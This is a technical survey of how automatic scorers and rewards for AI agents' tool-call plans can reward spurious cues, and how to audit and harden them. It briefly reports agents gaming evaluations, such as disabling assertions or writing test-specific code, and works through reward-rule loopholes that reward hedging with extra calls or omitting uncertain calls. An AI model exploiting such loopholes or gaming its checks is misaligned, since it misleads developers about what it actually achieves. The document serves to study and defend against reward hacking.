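# Auditing and hardening reward signals that score tool-use plans

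## What scores a tool-use plan, and what counts as a spurious cue

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling outside programs, such as a calendar, a search engine or a database. Each tool call consists of a tool name and arguments, and a plan is the ordered set of calls for one task. Developers use automatic scorers to choose among candidate plans and to train the agent. A scorer can give high scores for spurious cues, which are features that accompany good plans but don't make them good, such as a large number of calls, a familiar tool name or a confident commentary. Auditing a scorer means measuring how much its scores depend on these cues, and hardening it means changing the scorer, or the data used to build it, to reduce that dependence.

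Suppose a user writes, "Move Thursday's budget review to Friday at 10 and let the guests know." The agent has a calendar tool and an email tool, and an earlier lookup returned `ev_204` as the review's identifier. There are two candidate plans.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Call 1 | `update_event(id="ev_204", start="Fri 10:00", sendUpdates="all")` | `update_event(id="ev_240", start="Fri 10:00", sendUpdates="all")` |
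| Call 2 | none | `send_email(to="guests", text="Budget review moved to Friday 10:00")` |
| Commentary | "Done." | "I checked the event carefully, moved it and notified every guest." |

Plan A does the job with one call. Its last argument copies the `sendUpdates` option from Google's calendar tool, where the value "all" notifies every guest, according to the *Events* reference page. Plan B looks more thorough, but two digits of its identifier are swapped, so it moves a different meeting and then announces a change that was never made.

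The scorer receives text. The reward model in *ToolRM* (Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025), trained at IBM, takes as input the catalogue of available tools, the conversation so far and the proposed calls. In the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, a catalogue entry gives the tool's name and a schema of the arguments it accepts. The scorer has no access to the tool itself, such as a calendar, so it has to predict from the text what a call would do. Some scorers instead receive the whole trajectory, which is the full record of a run, including the agent's reasoning and the tools' replies.

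### Four kinds of scorer

A rule-based reward is a scorer written as code, usually code that compares the calls with a reference answer. A typical example in OpenAI's *Graders* guide gives half a point if the tool name matches the reference and half a point if the arguments match character for character. With Plan A as the reference, Plan B would score 0.5 because it calls the right tool with the wrong arguments. The sample code inspects only the first call, so the email would not affect the score. OpenAI is retiring its graders, but the pattern is common elsewhere. The guide notes that exact matching wrongly marks down `1` where the reference has `1.0`. Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, therefore convert values to a common form before comparing them. More fundamentally, the rule works only when there is a reference answer. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning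 Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) says developers turned to learned scorers because of this limit and the risk of rejecting correct answers.

A scalar reward model is a trained network that outputs one number for each candidate. Agarwal and colleagues built theirs from language models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They replaced the final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs this number. The reward model needs reference answers during training but not afterwards.

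An LLM judge is a language model that gives a written verdict on one candidate or a pair. Agarwal and colleagues tested judges by showing them two plans in random order, because judges can favour a plan for its position, and asking for a short explanation before the verdict.

A process reward model rates each step, not only the final result. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's input as the history of actions and tool replies, the candidate next action and the tool descriptions. Such a model could penalize the call on `ev_240` before the agent had written any email.

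These categories can overlap. *AgentV-RL* (2026) also separates judges, models that give one scalar to a whole solution, and step-level models. But the step-level scorers of Li and colleagues pick the better of two actions, in some versions after writing out their reasoning, so they work like LLM judges while evaluating individual steps as process reward models do.

### What the scores are for

In best-of-n selection, the policy (the model that chooses the actions) produces n candidates and the scorer picks one. Agarwal and colleagues drew 32 candidates per request from Qwen3-0.6B and let their largest scorer choose. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 39.5% to 64.4%, slightly above the 63.8% that the roughly fifty times larger Qwen3-32B reached by answering once. For the 1.7-billion-parameter version, total errors fell from 742 to 573, but calls made where no tool fitted the request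 rose from 185 to 210. Agarwal and colleagues took this as a sign that the scorer tends to favour outputs that contain a call. Li and colleagues ran the same kind of selection with eight candidates and found that scorers that were right less than half the time on their benchmark often made the agent's results worse than using no scorer.

Agarwal and colleagues used their scorer to filter training data, keeping the 8,000 highest-ranked of 16,000 examples. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 62.5% after training on this half, compared with 61.0% after training on the full set and 58.4% after training on a random half. The lead over the full set is small and comes from one base model, though the lead over the random half is harder to attribute to chance.

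In reinforcement learning, the score becomes the training signal. Laskar and colleagues used GRPO, in which the policy generates a group of answers to each request (eight in their case) and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. A flaw in the scorer probably matters most in reinforcement learning, because training can push the policy towards plans with more and more of whatever the scorer rewards, while selection and filtering can only pick from existing plans. OpenAI's guide uses the term "grader hacking" for the symptom, which is high marks from the model grader but poor marks from human experts.

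### Learning a scalar reward from pairs

Scalar reward models usually learn from comparisons. The training data hold a request $x$, a better plan $y_+$ and a worse plan $y_-$, and the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns the two scores into a probability of preference:

$$p(y_+ \succ y_- \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_+)}}{e^{r(x,y_+)} + e^{r(x,y_-)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_+) - r(x,y_-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

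Two plans with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 0.5 raises the higher-scoring plan's chance to 62%, and a gap of 2 raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the network to maximise the average log probability that the better plan in each pair is preferred. Agarwal and colleagues used 180,000 pairs. In each pair, the better plan was the reference call from a public dataset, and the worse one was a wrong call that one of eleven language models had produced.

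The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes nothing, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. Agarwal and colleagues add a small penalty that keeps scores centred on zero. The formula also doesn't depend on why one plan is better. Suppose a scorer can detect only which plan has more calls, and the longer plan is better in 90% of the training pairs. The objective is then at its maximum when the longer plan scores $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$ higher, because that gap corresponds to a 90% preference. A real network can also read the calls' arguments, but training still tends to give call count some weight as long as it helps to predict the label.

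### Spurious cues, reliance and groups

Call count in that example is a spurious cue, meaning a feature that goes with high reward in the data but does not make the action better. The standard vocabulary comes from research on classifiers. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained an image model to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where waterbirds mostly appeared in front of water. They divided the images into groups, one for each combination of label and background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. On new images, the model's average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy in the group where it did worst, was only 60.0%.

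For pairs of plans, two groups are often enough: those where the cue points to the better plan and those where it points to the worse one. Suppose the longer plan is better in 900 of 1,000 test pairs, and the scorer gets 98% of these right. In the other 100, the shorter plan is better, and the scorer gets 30% right.

| Group | Pairs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer plan is better | 900 | 882 | 98% |
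| Shorter plan is better | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 912 | 91.2% |

The scorer does worse than a coin flip in the second group, despite its 91.2% average accuracy. The average also depends on the mix of the two groups. With the same scorer, a test set split evenly between them would give 64%, and one in which the longer plan is better 99% of the time would give 97.3%. As a policy's plans change during training, so does the mix, so an average from before training is a poor guide to accuracy later on.

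A low worst-group accuracy does not yet show that the cue is to blame. Short correct plans may happen to occur in harder tasks. What settles the matter is reliance, meaning how much the score changes when the cue changes and everything relevant stays fixed. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define it for reward models as an average treatment effect, the quantity that a randomised trial estimates:

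$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big]$$

Here $X$ is the request, and $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are the same response with and without the feature. Two inputs that differ only in one chosen feature form a counterfactual pair. Plan A with "Done." and Plan A with Plan B's confident comment are such a pair, since the comment doesn't change the calendar. If the second version scores 0.5 higher, the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a 62% chance of being preferred, even though both versions take the same actions.

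Comparing the average score of all plans with long comments to that of all plans with short ones does not isolate the effect of comment length. Reber and colleagues explain why, using sentiment as an example. If the negative responses in a dataset also have more typos, the difference in averages mixes the effect of sentiment with that of typos, and it can be large even if sentiment has no effect on the reward model's scores. Adding a feature to responses that lack it may also change the score by a different amount than removing it from responses that have it.

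### How actions differ from text answers

These definitions carry over from text to actions, but "everything relevant" has to be decided differently for a tool call than for an essay. A one-character mistake that would be a typo in an essay can be enough to make a tool call wrong. A test case from Agarwal and colleagues differs from the correct call only in setting `player_count` to 5 instead of 6, and in sample data from Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents*, a call switches off `device_3` where the reference has `device_2`. Some of these errors take arithmetic to find. In the example prompt that Agarwal and colleagues print for their scorer, a person is 5 feet 10 inches tall, but the call passes a height of 68 inches instead of 70. Replacing `1.0` with `1` is just as small an edit but usually does no harm, so how similar two calls look is a poor guide to how similar their effects are.

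An addition that looks helpful can also be destructive. Google's calendar method overwrites any list that a call specifies. If a call moves the budget review and also passes an `attendees` list containing only one new guest, it looks more complete than Plan A but removes everyone else from the meeting.

Renaming, by contrast, changes the text of a plan a great deal without changing what the plan does. If `update_event` becomes `qz_17` in both the catalogue and the call, the action is the same as before. When building their training data, Agarwal and colleagues replaced function and parameter names with random strings so that the models generating wrong calls could not fall back on memorised examples. The renaming has to be consistent, since a new name in the call alone refers to a tool that does not exist. It also works only if the rest of the catalogue explains what the tool is for. The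 Model Context Protocol makes tool descriptions optional. Where there is none, the name may be the only statement of the tool's purpose, and a scorer that uses it is then using real evidence.

Plan length is harder to classify, because it is sometimes a spurious cue and sometimes a real cost. If the identifier in Plan B were corrected, its email would be redundant, because the calendar would already have notified the guests and they would get two messages. A lower score for that plan would be fair. In other tasks the longer plan is the right one. Li and colleagues describe an agent that must copy files with a tool that works only inside the current folder. The agent must change folders first, and it fails if it copies straight away. On its page, Google advises reading an event and then updating it, which takes two calls instead of one, because the single-call method uses more of the user's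 quota.

Existing scorers differ in how they treat a surplus call. For the corrected Plan B, with Plan A as the reference, Google Cloud's exact-match metric returns 0, its precision metric (the share of proposed calls that appear in the reference) returns 0.5, and its in-order metric, which allows extra calls, returns 1. *ToolRM* (2025), a different project from the IBM model of the same name, sets the score to 0 whenever the number of calls differs from the reference. *MATCH* (2026) gives an unmatched call neither credit nor penalty. In their judge prompt, Agarwal and colleagues ask for attention to tools that the request does not need, and a few lines later tell the judge to ignore the length of the responses. A judge can follow both instructions only by checking whether the task requires each call.

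Checking the final answer will not reveal needless tool calls. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spurious Tool Use* that an agent can search the web during a mathematics problem, ignore the results and still answer correctly. A reward for correct answers then reinforces the search along with everything else the agent did. They call a correlation between a cue and a tool choice spurious when the cue makes the policy much more likely to select the tool than the task alone would, and the tool gives no advantage on that task. They measure the effect as the rate of calls to the tool with the cue present minus the rate with it absent, on the same questions. This is again a measure of reliance, but of the policy's reliance on the cue instead of the scorer's. In their training experiments, it reached 39 percentage points.

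## Reading the reward rules and the preference data

An auditor can find some spurious cues without running any model. With a rule-based reward, the auditor can calculate from the code what score a wasteful or wrong plan would get. A learned scorer has no such rules to read, but the auditor can count which surface features appear more often in the preferred plans in the preference data it was trained on.

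### A rule with partial credit

Laskar and colleagues trained their policies on this reward:

$$R = \max\big(0,\; 0.2\,f + 0.3\,n + 0.5\,a - 0.1\,s\big)$$

The format term $f$ is 1 if the output parses as a list of calls. If it doesn't, the whole reward is 0. The name term $n$ is the share of reference calls that the output matches with a call to the same tool. The argument term $a$ is the share of reference arguments to which the output gives the right value, averaged over the matched calls. One argument that the reference lacks takes 25% off a call's share, two take off 50%, and so on. The term $s$ counts the calls beyond the number in the reference. If the reference contains no call, the reward is instead 1 for making no call and 0 for making any.

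For a request with one reference call that has two arguments, the correct call followed by two surplus ones scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A single call with one of the two arguments wrong scores 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. This order seems right because the first output does the job, but a third surplus call would reverse it. The rule also deducts 0.1 for a surplus call whether it reads a calendar or deletes a file.

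The budget-review example shows how little the score may have to do with the damage. Here Plan A is the reference, with three arguments.

| Output | What happens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | The right meeting moves | 1.00 |
| Plan A with an `attendees` list naming one new guest | The right meeting moves and loses its other guests | 0.875 |
| Plan A and two needless lookups | The right meeting moves | 0.80 |
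| Plan B | The wrong meeting moves and the guests get a false announcement | 0.73 |
| Plan A and three needless lookups | The right meeting moves | 0.70 |

A policy trained on this rule can learn to hedge by calling two tools instead of choosing one. Suppose each of two tools is equally likely to be the right one, given what the policy can predict, and the policy would fill in the right tool's arguments correctly. Calling one tool scores 1.0 if it is the right one and 0.2 if it isn't, which averages 0.6. Calling both always scores 0.9. More generally, calling both scores higher on average unless the policy assigns one tool at least an 87.5% chance of being right.

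When a policy is unsure only about a call's arguments, the rule can give a higher score for leaving the call out. The argument term averages only over matched calls, so a plan that makes one of two reference calls correctly and omits the other scores 0.2 + 0.15 + 0.5 = 0.85. Adding the second call with all its arguments wrong lowers the score to 0.75. Laskar and colleagues report exact-match accuracy, which they define as the share of requests for which the output reproduces every reference call. By that definition, surplus calls don't lower the accuracy, so it can't be used to detect hedging.

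Their code also has a switch for a binary reward, which is 1 if every reference call matches in name and in all arguments, and 0 otherwise. This removes partial credit for partly correct arguments and unfinished plans. As they describe it, however, the condition covers only the reference calls, so a policy that hedges by making extra calls might still get a reward of 1.

The drawback of the binary rule is a sparser signal. When all eight answers in a GRPO group score 0, there is no difference in reward to learn from. If a model gets 20% of requests exactly right and all requests are equally hard, this happens in $0.8^8 \approx 17\%$ of groups, and more often if difficulty varies. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, had a similar problem in pilot runs. Their models learned to write valid calls well before they reliably picked the right tools, which left the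 reward for completed steps too sparse to learn from, so they added points for the tool name alone. However, Laskar and colleagues mention that Nemotron-Tool-N1, which another group trained with a binary reward, beat several models trained on worked examples. They give no results for their own binary switch, so how much it would hurt training in their setting is unknown.

Training examples can create a shortcut that isn't visible in the reward rule's code. In Glaive, one of the three datasets that Laskar and colleagues used, the correct response makes no tool call in 73.3% of the training examples, so a policy that never called a tool would get full marks on all of these. The share is 56.1% in ToolACE and zero in xLAM. After GRPO on ToolACE, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on xLAM fell from 76.6% to 41.4%, which would be consistent with the model having learned not to call tools. But GRPO on Glaive instead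 raised it to 79.2%, so the share of no-call examples can't be the whole explanation.

### Argument keys, extra calls and mentions of tools

Abdelaziz and colleagues built their reward around coverage, the share of reference steps that a plan completes in the right order. A step counts as complete if the plan has a call with the same tool name and all the same argument keys, whatever their values. Plan B's call on `ev_240` therefore gets full coverage. It also passes a separate validity check, which tests whether the call runs without error on a live server, because `ev_240` is a real meeting.

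As a repair, they added a term for the share of argument values that match the reference. The full reward is

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{valid}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{coverage}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{name}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{value}} + 0.15\,R_{\text{efficiency}}$$

where the last term is zero or negative and charges for excess calls. Plan A scores the maximum, 1.3. The same call on the wrong meeting has two of three values right and scores 1.27. Moving the right meeting after one needless lookup scores only 1.2, because half of the calls then have a tool name that isn't in the reference. The wrong action beats the right one, so the repair is too weak for this case. In GRPO a gap of 0.03 can still matter when the answers in a group differ in nothing else, since the usual version divides by the spread of scores in the group. Larger differences in the other terms would drown it.

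*ResT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores argument values as well as argument names, but separately. The reward adds up a point for tool names, a point per reference call for argument names and a point for each correct value, then divides by the maximum. If the reference is a single call with one argument, such as the path of a file to delete, a call with the right tool and argument name but the wrong path scores 2/3. Because the rule compares sets of tool names, repeating a call doesn't lower the tool-name score. As a countermeasure, the paper changes the training instead of the reward, raising the learning weight of argument tokens and lowering that of format tokens as training goes on. A quarter of the training data also has randomised tool and argument names, so that the policy has to read the descriptions.

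A coverage reward invites extra calls, as Abdelaziz and colleagues point out, because each further call is another chance to match a reference step. Their efficiency term sets a budget of the number of reference calls plus half as many again, rounded up:

$$R_{\text{efficiency}} = -0.5 \cdot \frac{\max(0,\; \text{calls} - B)}{B}, \qquad B = g + \lceil 0.5\,g \rceil$$

Here $g$ is the number of reference calls, and for $g = 4$ the budget is six. Three calls beyond the budget lower the reward by 0.15 × 0.25 ≈ 0.04, while completing one more of the four steps adds 0.125. If we ignore the tool-name term, three speculative calls raise the expected reward whenever they have a better than 30% chance of completing a missing step, so the penalty reduces the incentive to make them but doesn't remove it.

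The slack allows for the exploratory calls that some tasks need. Abdelaziz and colleagues retrained Qwen3-4B with parts of the reward switched off. Removing the efficiency term lowered the model's score on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard from 29.0 to 25.0. Keeping the term but removing the slack lowered it to 22.4. Removing the value-matching term lowered the score on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, from 28.6 to 24.5, but raised the Berkeley score to 30.6. These figures come from one base model and measure task success, so they are weak evidence of how many needless calls remain.

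Ready-made reward functions can be much cruder. Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe a library, AgentTune, with 26 of them. Several reward the appearance of tool use:

| Function | Score |
|---|---|
| `reward_tool_used` | 1.0 if the record contains any message from a tool |
| `tool_chain_reward` | 0.1 for each tool name in the output, up to 0.4 |
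| `search_grounding_reward` | 0 to 0.4, rising with the number of tool calls |
| `message_id_citation_reward` | 0.2 if an email address or message identifier appears |

By these descriptions, a search whose results the agent ignores gets the full reward from `reward_tool_used`. A comment such as "I could use update_event or send_email here" would earn 0.2 from `tool_chain_reward` even if the agent made no tool calls. The third function has "grounding" in its name but only counts calls, so an auditor has to check what a function computes rather than rely on its name.

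Developers usually combine such functions with a check of the answer. In the library's calculator example, a correct answer gets 80% of the weight and using the calculator gets 20%. This weighting still favours calling the calculator for sums the model could do without it. Lyngkhoi and colleagues also list a bug in which one default reward configuration gives the same score to a well-formed call, a malformed call and no call. An auditor could catch this by scoring one handwritten example of each.

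The library also has some countermeasures. One function scores whether arguments fit the tool's schema and subtracts points for duplicate calls and loops. Another caps an LLM judge's score at 0.2 if the answer shares no vocabulary with the retrieved passages, though copying a word or two from a passage would presumably lift the cap. In their main experiment, Lyngkhoi and colleagues rewarded a legal-contract search agent for correct answers, coverage of the evidence and fewer searches. Exact-match accuracy rose from 60% to 69%, while searches per question fell slightly from 3.00 to 2.90.

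Graders that check outcomes instead of the text of calls also have loopholes. *Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, 2025) gives examples. On coding tasks, some models disabled assertions or wrote logic that applied only to the tests. On security tasks meant to measure whether a model could exploit a particular vulnerability, some crashed the server with a generic flood of requests. A grader that checks only whether the server is down would accept the flood as well as the intended exploit, and an auditor could see that from the grader's code before any model runs.

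### Counting features in preference data

Preference data has too many possible surface features for an auditor to list by hand. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search. A language model, GPT-4o, reads small batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of Python that returns true or false, such as a test for whether a response has more than 300 words. A second model checks that each line matches its description and sends faulty ones back for repair. The pipeline also merges near-duplicates, which reduced 625 proposals to 172 on one dataset of sentence pairs.

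Then the counting starts. The pipeline runs every pattern on every example and tabulates the result against the label. Suppose the pattern is "two or more calls" and the data hold 1,000 pairs of plans:

| | Better plans | Worse plans |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more calls | 600 | 300 |
| One call | 400 | 700 |

The odds of being the better plan are 600 to 300 with the pattern and 400 to 700 without it. The odds ratio is 2 / 0.571 = 3.5, where 1 would mean no association. Precision is 67%, meaning that 67% of plans with the pattern are the better plan. Fisher's exact test, a significance test, gives the probability of a table at least this lopsided if pattern and label were unrelated. When hundreds of patterns are tested, some would pass by luck, so the pipeline applies a correction that limits the expected share of finds that are false. It also repeats the test on the held-back 30% of the data.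 A pattern needs an odds ratio of at least 1.5 in both tests.

Ravuru and Srivastava ran this part of the pipeline on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected text answers with six subsets.

| Subset | Significant patterns | Example | Goes with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 163 | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 |
| Safety | 61 | Request for personal information met by a refusal phrase | Preferred | 161 |
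| Math | 4 | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Preferred | 22.7 |
| Factuality | 3 | Markdown section headers | Preferred | 2.83 |
| Ties | 195 | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.00 |
| Precise IF | 0 | None of 95 candidates passed | | |

Not every pattern in this table is spurious. Refusing to hand over personal information is often the right response, so the refusal phrase is close to what the Safety labels are meant to measure. The opening phrase in Math has no such justification, and neither do mismatched parentheses, another pattern from that subset, which are associated with *preferred* answers at an odds ratio of 3.34. The pipeline can't separate spurious patterns from legitimate ones, so someone who knows the task has to.

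No reward model took part in this run, so Ravuru and Srivastava go too far when they say that the pipeline recovers known biases of reward models, including a bias towards length. In Focus and Ties, long answers tend to be rejected, so a reward model that favours length would lose accuracy there.

The empty result for Precise IF, the subset on following precise instructions, is also hard to interpret. As Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge, the subset may have no surface signal, or it may have one that their one-line expressions can't capture. The same limit would apply to plans. A line of Python can count calls, check for a tool name or measure a comment's length, but it can't determine which of two valid meetings the user meant.

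### Hiding part of the input

Some cues are too diffuse to catch with a list of patterns, and the way developers build preference pairs for tool use could produce one. In pairs like those behind IBM's ToolRM, the correct calls come from a dataset and the wrong ones from models, and the two sources may differ in style for reasons unrelated to correctness. One might write `10:00` and the other `10:00:00`, or one might spell out optional arguments that the other leaves at their defaults. A scorer could then separate the pairs by recognising each call's source. IBM's use of eleven models dilutes the style of any single model, but differences between the dataset and all eleven models would remain. This is an inference from how the pairs are built, not a measured result.

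If a scorer learned to rely on authorship, its accuracy on pairs of the same kind would overstate its usefulness in best-of-n selection, where one policy writes every candidate and authorship can't distinguish them.

A partial-input baseline would expose the problem. The auditor trains a scorer on the same pairs but hides information needed for a sound judgement. For tool calls, that means hiding the request, the catalogue and the earlier tool replies, so the scorer sees only the two plans. Nobody can tell from the plans alone whether `ev_204` or `ev_240` is the budget review, so the scorer should be right about half the time on such pairs unless the plans contain other clues to the label. With 1,000 held-out pairs, chance alone would rarely push accuracy above 53% or 54%. An accuracy of 75% would mean that the plans contain such clues.

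The method has a well-known precedent in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018). The paper studied datasets where a model must decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. A simple classifier that saw only the second sentence was right on about 67% of one dataset and 53% of another, compared with about a third for guessing.

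A high baseline score on tool calls can be partly legitimate, because malformed syntax is a real error and is visible in the plan alone. The auditor can drop pairs with malformed calls, or put all calls into one standard format, and retrain the baseline. If accuracy stays high, a natural repair would be to draw the correct and incorrect calls from the same set of models.

A score near 50% doesn't show that the data is free of cues either, since some cues exist only in the combination of inputs. Three of the ten patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava kept for their sentence pairs measure how many words the two sentences share, and a classifier that sees only one sentence can't detect that overlap. The equivalent for tool use would be a word that appears in both the request and the tool's name.

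### A cue in the data need not be a cue in the score

A cue in a rule-based reward affects the score by construction, but a learned scorer may ignore a cue in its training data. Ravuru and Srivastava tested this by training two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the same sentence pairs. They then edited each of the ten patterns out of examples without changing the correct label, and checked whether the models' predictions changed. BERT relied on nine of the patterns and RoBERTa on six.

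BERT and RoBERTa differ on three patterns. One combines a word like "there" or "is" in the first sentence with "no" or "none" in the second, and has an odds ratio of 5.39. Removing it lowered BERT's probability for the associated label by about 7 percentage points and had no detectable effect on RoBERTa in 78 examples. The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, failed the test on both models, but the test had only 27 usable examples and could easily have missed a real effect.

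The null result was clearer for film reviews. Words such as "superb" and "terrible" predict the label well, with odds ratios averaging about 5 on each of two datasets. Yet none of the 13 patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava could test there noticeably changed BERT's predictions, probably because the rest of the review still showed what the writer thought. Retraining the model to discount eight of these patterns on one dataset did not improve its accuracy, which was 92.1% before and 91.9% after.

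## Labelled comparisons of good and bad tool use

Researchers test how accurately a scorer rates actions by running it on actions whose quality they already know, because counting features in the training data shows only what the scorer could have learned. Most tests use pairs of a better and a worse candidate, and accuracy is the share of pairs in which the scorer ranks the better one higher. Six benchmarks test tool use this way, though two of them label single steps or whole runs instead of pairs.

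### Why two benchmarks rank scorers differently

FC-RewardBench, from IBM's *ToolRM*, has 1,500 pairs of correct and wrong tool calls, with each pair answering a single request. The requests, catalogues and correct calls come from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. For the wrong calls, Agarwal and colleagues collected failed attempts by 25 models of 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters and drew one per request. The error is an incorrect argument value in 650 pairs, an incorrect tool name in 403 and the wrong number of calls in 245. In another 124 pairs, the output is malformed or the call breaks the tool's schema, so a scorer could catch the error without understanding the request.

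Agarwal and colleagues tested eight general reward models, which had learned from preferences between text answers, and six LLM judges with at least 70 billion parameters. Every judge was right on more than 80% of the pairs. Most of the reward models did worse, although they score highly on text answers, and their results varied widely. A scorer's accuracy on the benchmark correlated with its performance in best-of-n selection, at 0.84 on average. All 11 scorers in that comparison, including three of IBM's own, were scalar reward models, so the correlation is weak evidence about judges.

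In *One Model to Critique Them All*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) considered these wrong calls too easy for a strong scorer to spot. Their benchmark, TRBench-BFCL, has 2,983 pairs from 1,397 tasks on the same leaderboard, including tasks with several turns. The wrong answers come from seven models that do well on the leaderboard, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For tasks with several turns, each pair compares all the calls the model made in the turn where it went wrong with the reference calls for that turn.

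Two small scalar reward models were more accurate on these pairs than any of the ten frontier models tested as judges. InternLM2-7B-Reward, trained on preferences about dialogue, code and mathematics, was right on 71.2% of them, and an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model on 70.2%. The best frontier model, Claude 4 Sonnet, reached 64.2%.

Much of this reversal may come from how Li, Tu and colleagues calculate accuracy. Because a judge can favour a candidate for its position, they show the judge each pair in both orders and count the pair as correct only if both verdicts are right. Random guessing would therefore get a judge 25%, but it would get a scalar model 50%, because a scalar model scores each candidate separately and has no order to swap.

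A rough conversion puts the two on one scale. Suppose a judge knows the answer to some pairs and flips a fresh coin each time for the rest. If it is right in both orders on a share $c$ of the pairs, its accuracy in a single order is

$$a = \frac{1 + 2c}{3}$$

| Scorer | Kind | Reported accuracy | Guessing gets | Estimated single-order accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | Scalar | 71.2% | 50% | 71.2% |
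| Skywork-Reward, 8B | Scalar | 70.2% | 50% | 70.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Judge | 64.2% | 25% | 76.2% |
| Skywork-Critic, 70B | Judge | 60.3% | 25% | 73.5% |
| GPT-4o | Judge | 59.0% | 25% | 72.7% |

On this estimate, all ten frontier judges would beat InternLM2, since even the lowest, at 57.9%, converts to 72.0%. The estimate depends on the coin-flip assumption. If Claude 4 Sonnet made the same mistakes in both orders, its single-order accuracy would be 64.2%, and if all its failures came from favouring a position, it would be 82.1%. The published accuracies don't show where in this range its single-order accuracy falls.

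The harder negatives also lower scores. Even if all of GPT-4o's failures came from favouring a position, its single-order accuracy would be 79.5%. The same calculation puts five of the ten frontier judges below 80%, a score that every judge tested on FC-RewardBench exceeded. The two papers tested different sets of judges, so this comparison is only approximate.

Li, Tu and colleagues also note that the Skywork scalar model beat the Skywork judge, which was trained on similar data. They suggest that scalar models may generalise better to tool use when neither has had special training. But after the conversion the judge is about three points ahead, which undercuts this argument. Both kinds of scorer did poorly on pairs from multi-turn tasks. InternLM2 was right on 61.2% of them, and the frontier judges' 35% to 41% converts to between 56% and 61%.

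### Judging one step at a time

A wrong step early in a run can spoil the steps after it, so two of the benchmarks test whether a scorer can judge individual steps. ToolPRMBench, by Li, Yao and colleagues, has 984 pairs of candidate next actions from four sets of tool-use tasks. For some pairs, a model proposed an alternative to one step of a correct run. For others, a model attempted the whole task and failed, and an LLM then found the first mistake and wrote a correction. Three LLMs voted on whether the supposedly better action really was better.

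GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged between 73% and 75% over the four task sets. Four process reward models built for mathematics or web navigation averaged between 49% and 53%, about the same as guessing. A 4-billion-parameter model that Li, Yao and colleagues trained for tool use averaged 78.6%, but its training data included pairs from two of the four task sets. Its lead comes entirely from one of those two, the Berkeley tasks. On the other three sets, it averaged 76.0% and GPT-5 averaged 84.5%.

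The averages include some results well below 50%. On the Berkeley tasks, the three commercial judges were right on only 41% to 46% of the pairs. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of the mathematics models, was right on 29.7% of the pairs from one task set and 69.4% from another. A scorer that could not tell the actions apart would stay near 50% on every set, so the 29.7% suggests that the model responds to some feature associated with the wrong action in that set.

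For the commercial judges, the feature may be resemblance to the user's request, as in the file-copying example from the first section. Copying the files immediately looks closer to the request than changing folders first, but only changing folders first works. A judge that prefers whatever most resembles the request would get pairs like this one wrong. This is a guess, and the labels could also be wrong. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were two of the three models that had voted on the pairs, yet in the test they chose the supposedly worse action in more than half of the Berkeley pairs. Models may be more likely to agree that a proposed correction is better than to pick it in a blind comparison.

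*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 trajectories that five models produced on 200 tasks, with human labels for all 8,509 agent steps. A step gets +1 if it helps, 0 if it is neutral or exploratory and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. After a mistake, every step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the error or moves on to an unrelated subtask. Two annotators labelled each trajectory and agreed on 89.1% of the steps before discussing the rest.

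The best of 20 judges, Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning mode on, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps. But it picked the same first error as the annotators, or agreed with them that there was none, in only 65.8% of trajectories.

Fan and colleagues found that judges are biased towards positive labels. The best closed model and the best open one, Qwen3-30B, both often labelled neutral and harmful steps as helpful, and the bias was stronger in Qwen3-30B. Both models found neutral steps the hardest to label, probably because the value of a search may become clear only when the agent uses or ignores the result. In reinforcement learning, a scorer with this bias would reward steps that achieve nothing.

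Overall accuracy can hide a bias toward labelling steps helpful. Roughly 63% of all steps are helpful, going by the proportions Fan and colleagues report, so a scorer that labelled every step +1 would be right about that often. Eight of the 20 judges were less accurate than this baseline. On the Berkeley tasks, where about 77% of steps are helpful, only three of the 20 beat the equivalent baseline. Accuracy on the harmful steps alone would be more informative, for the same reason that worst-group accuracy is.

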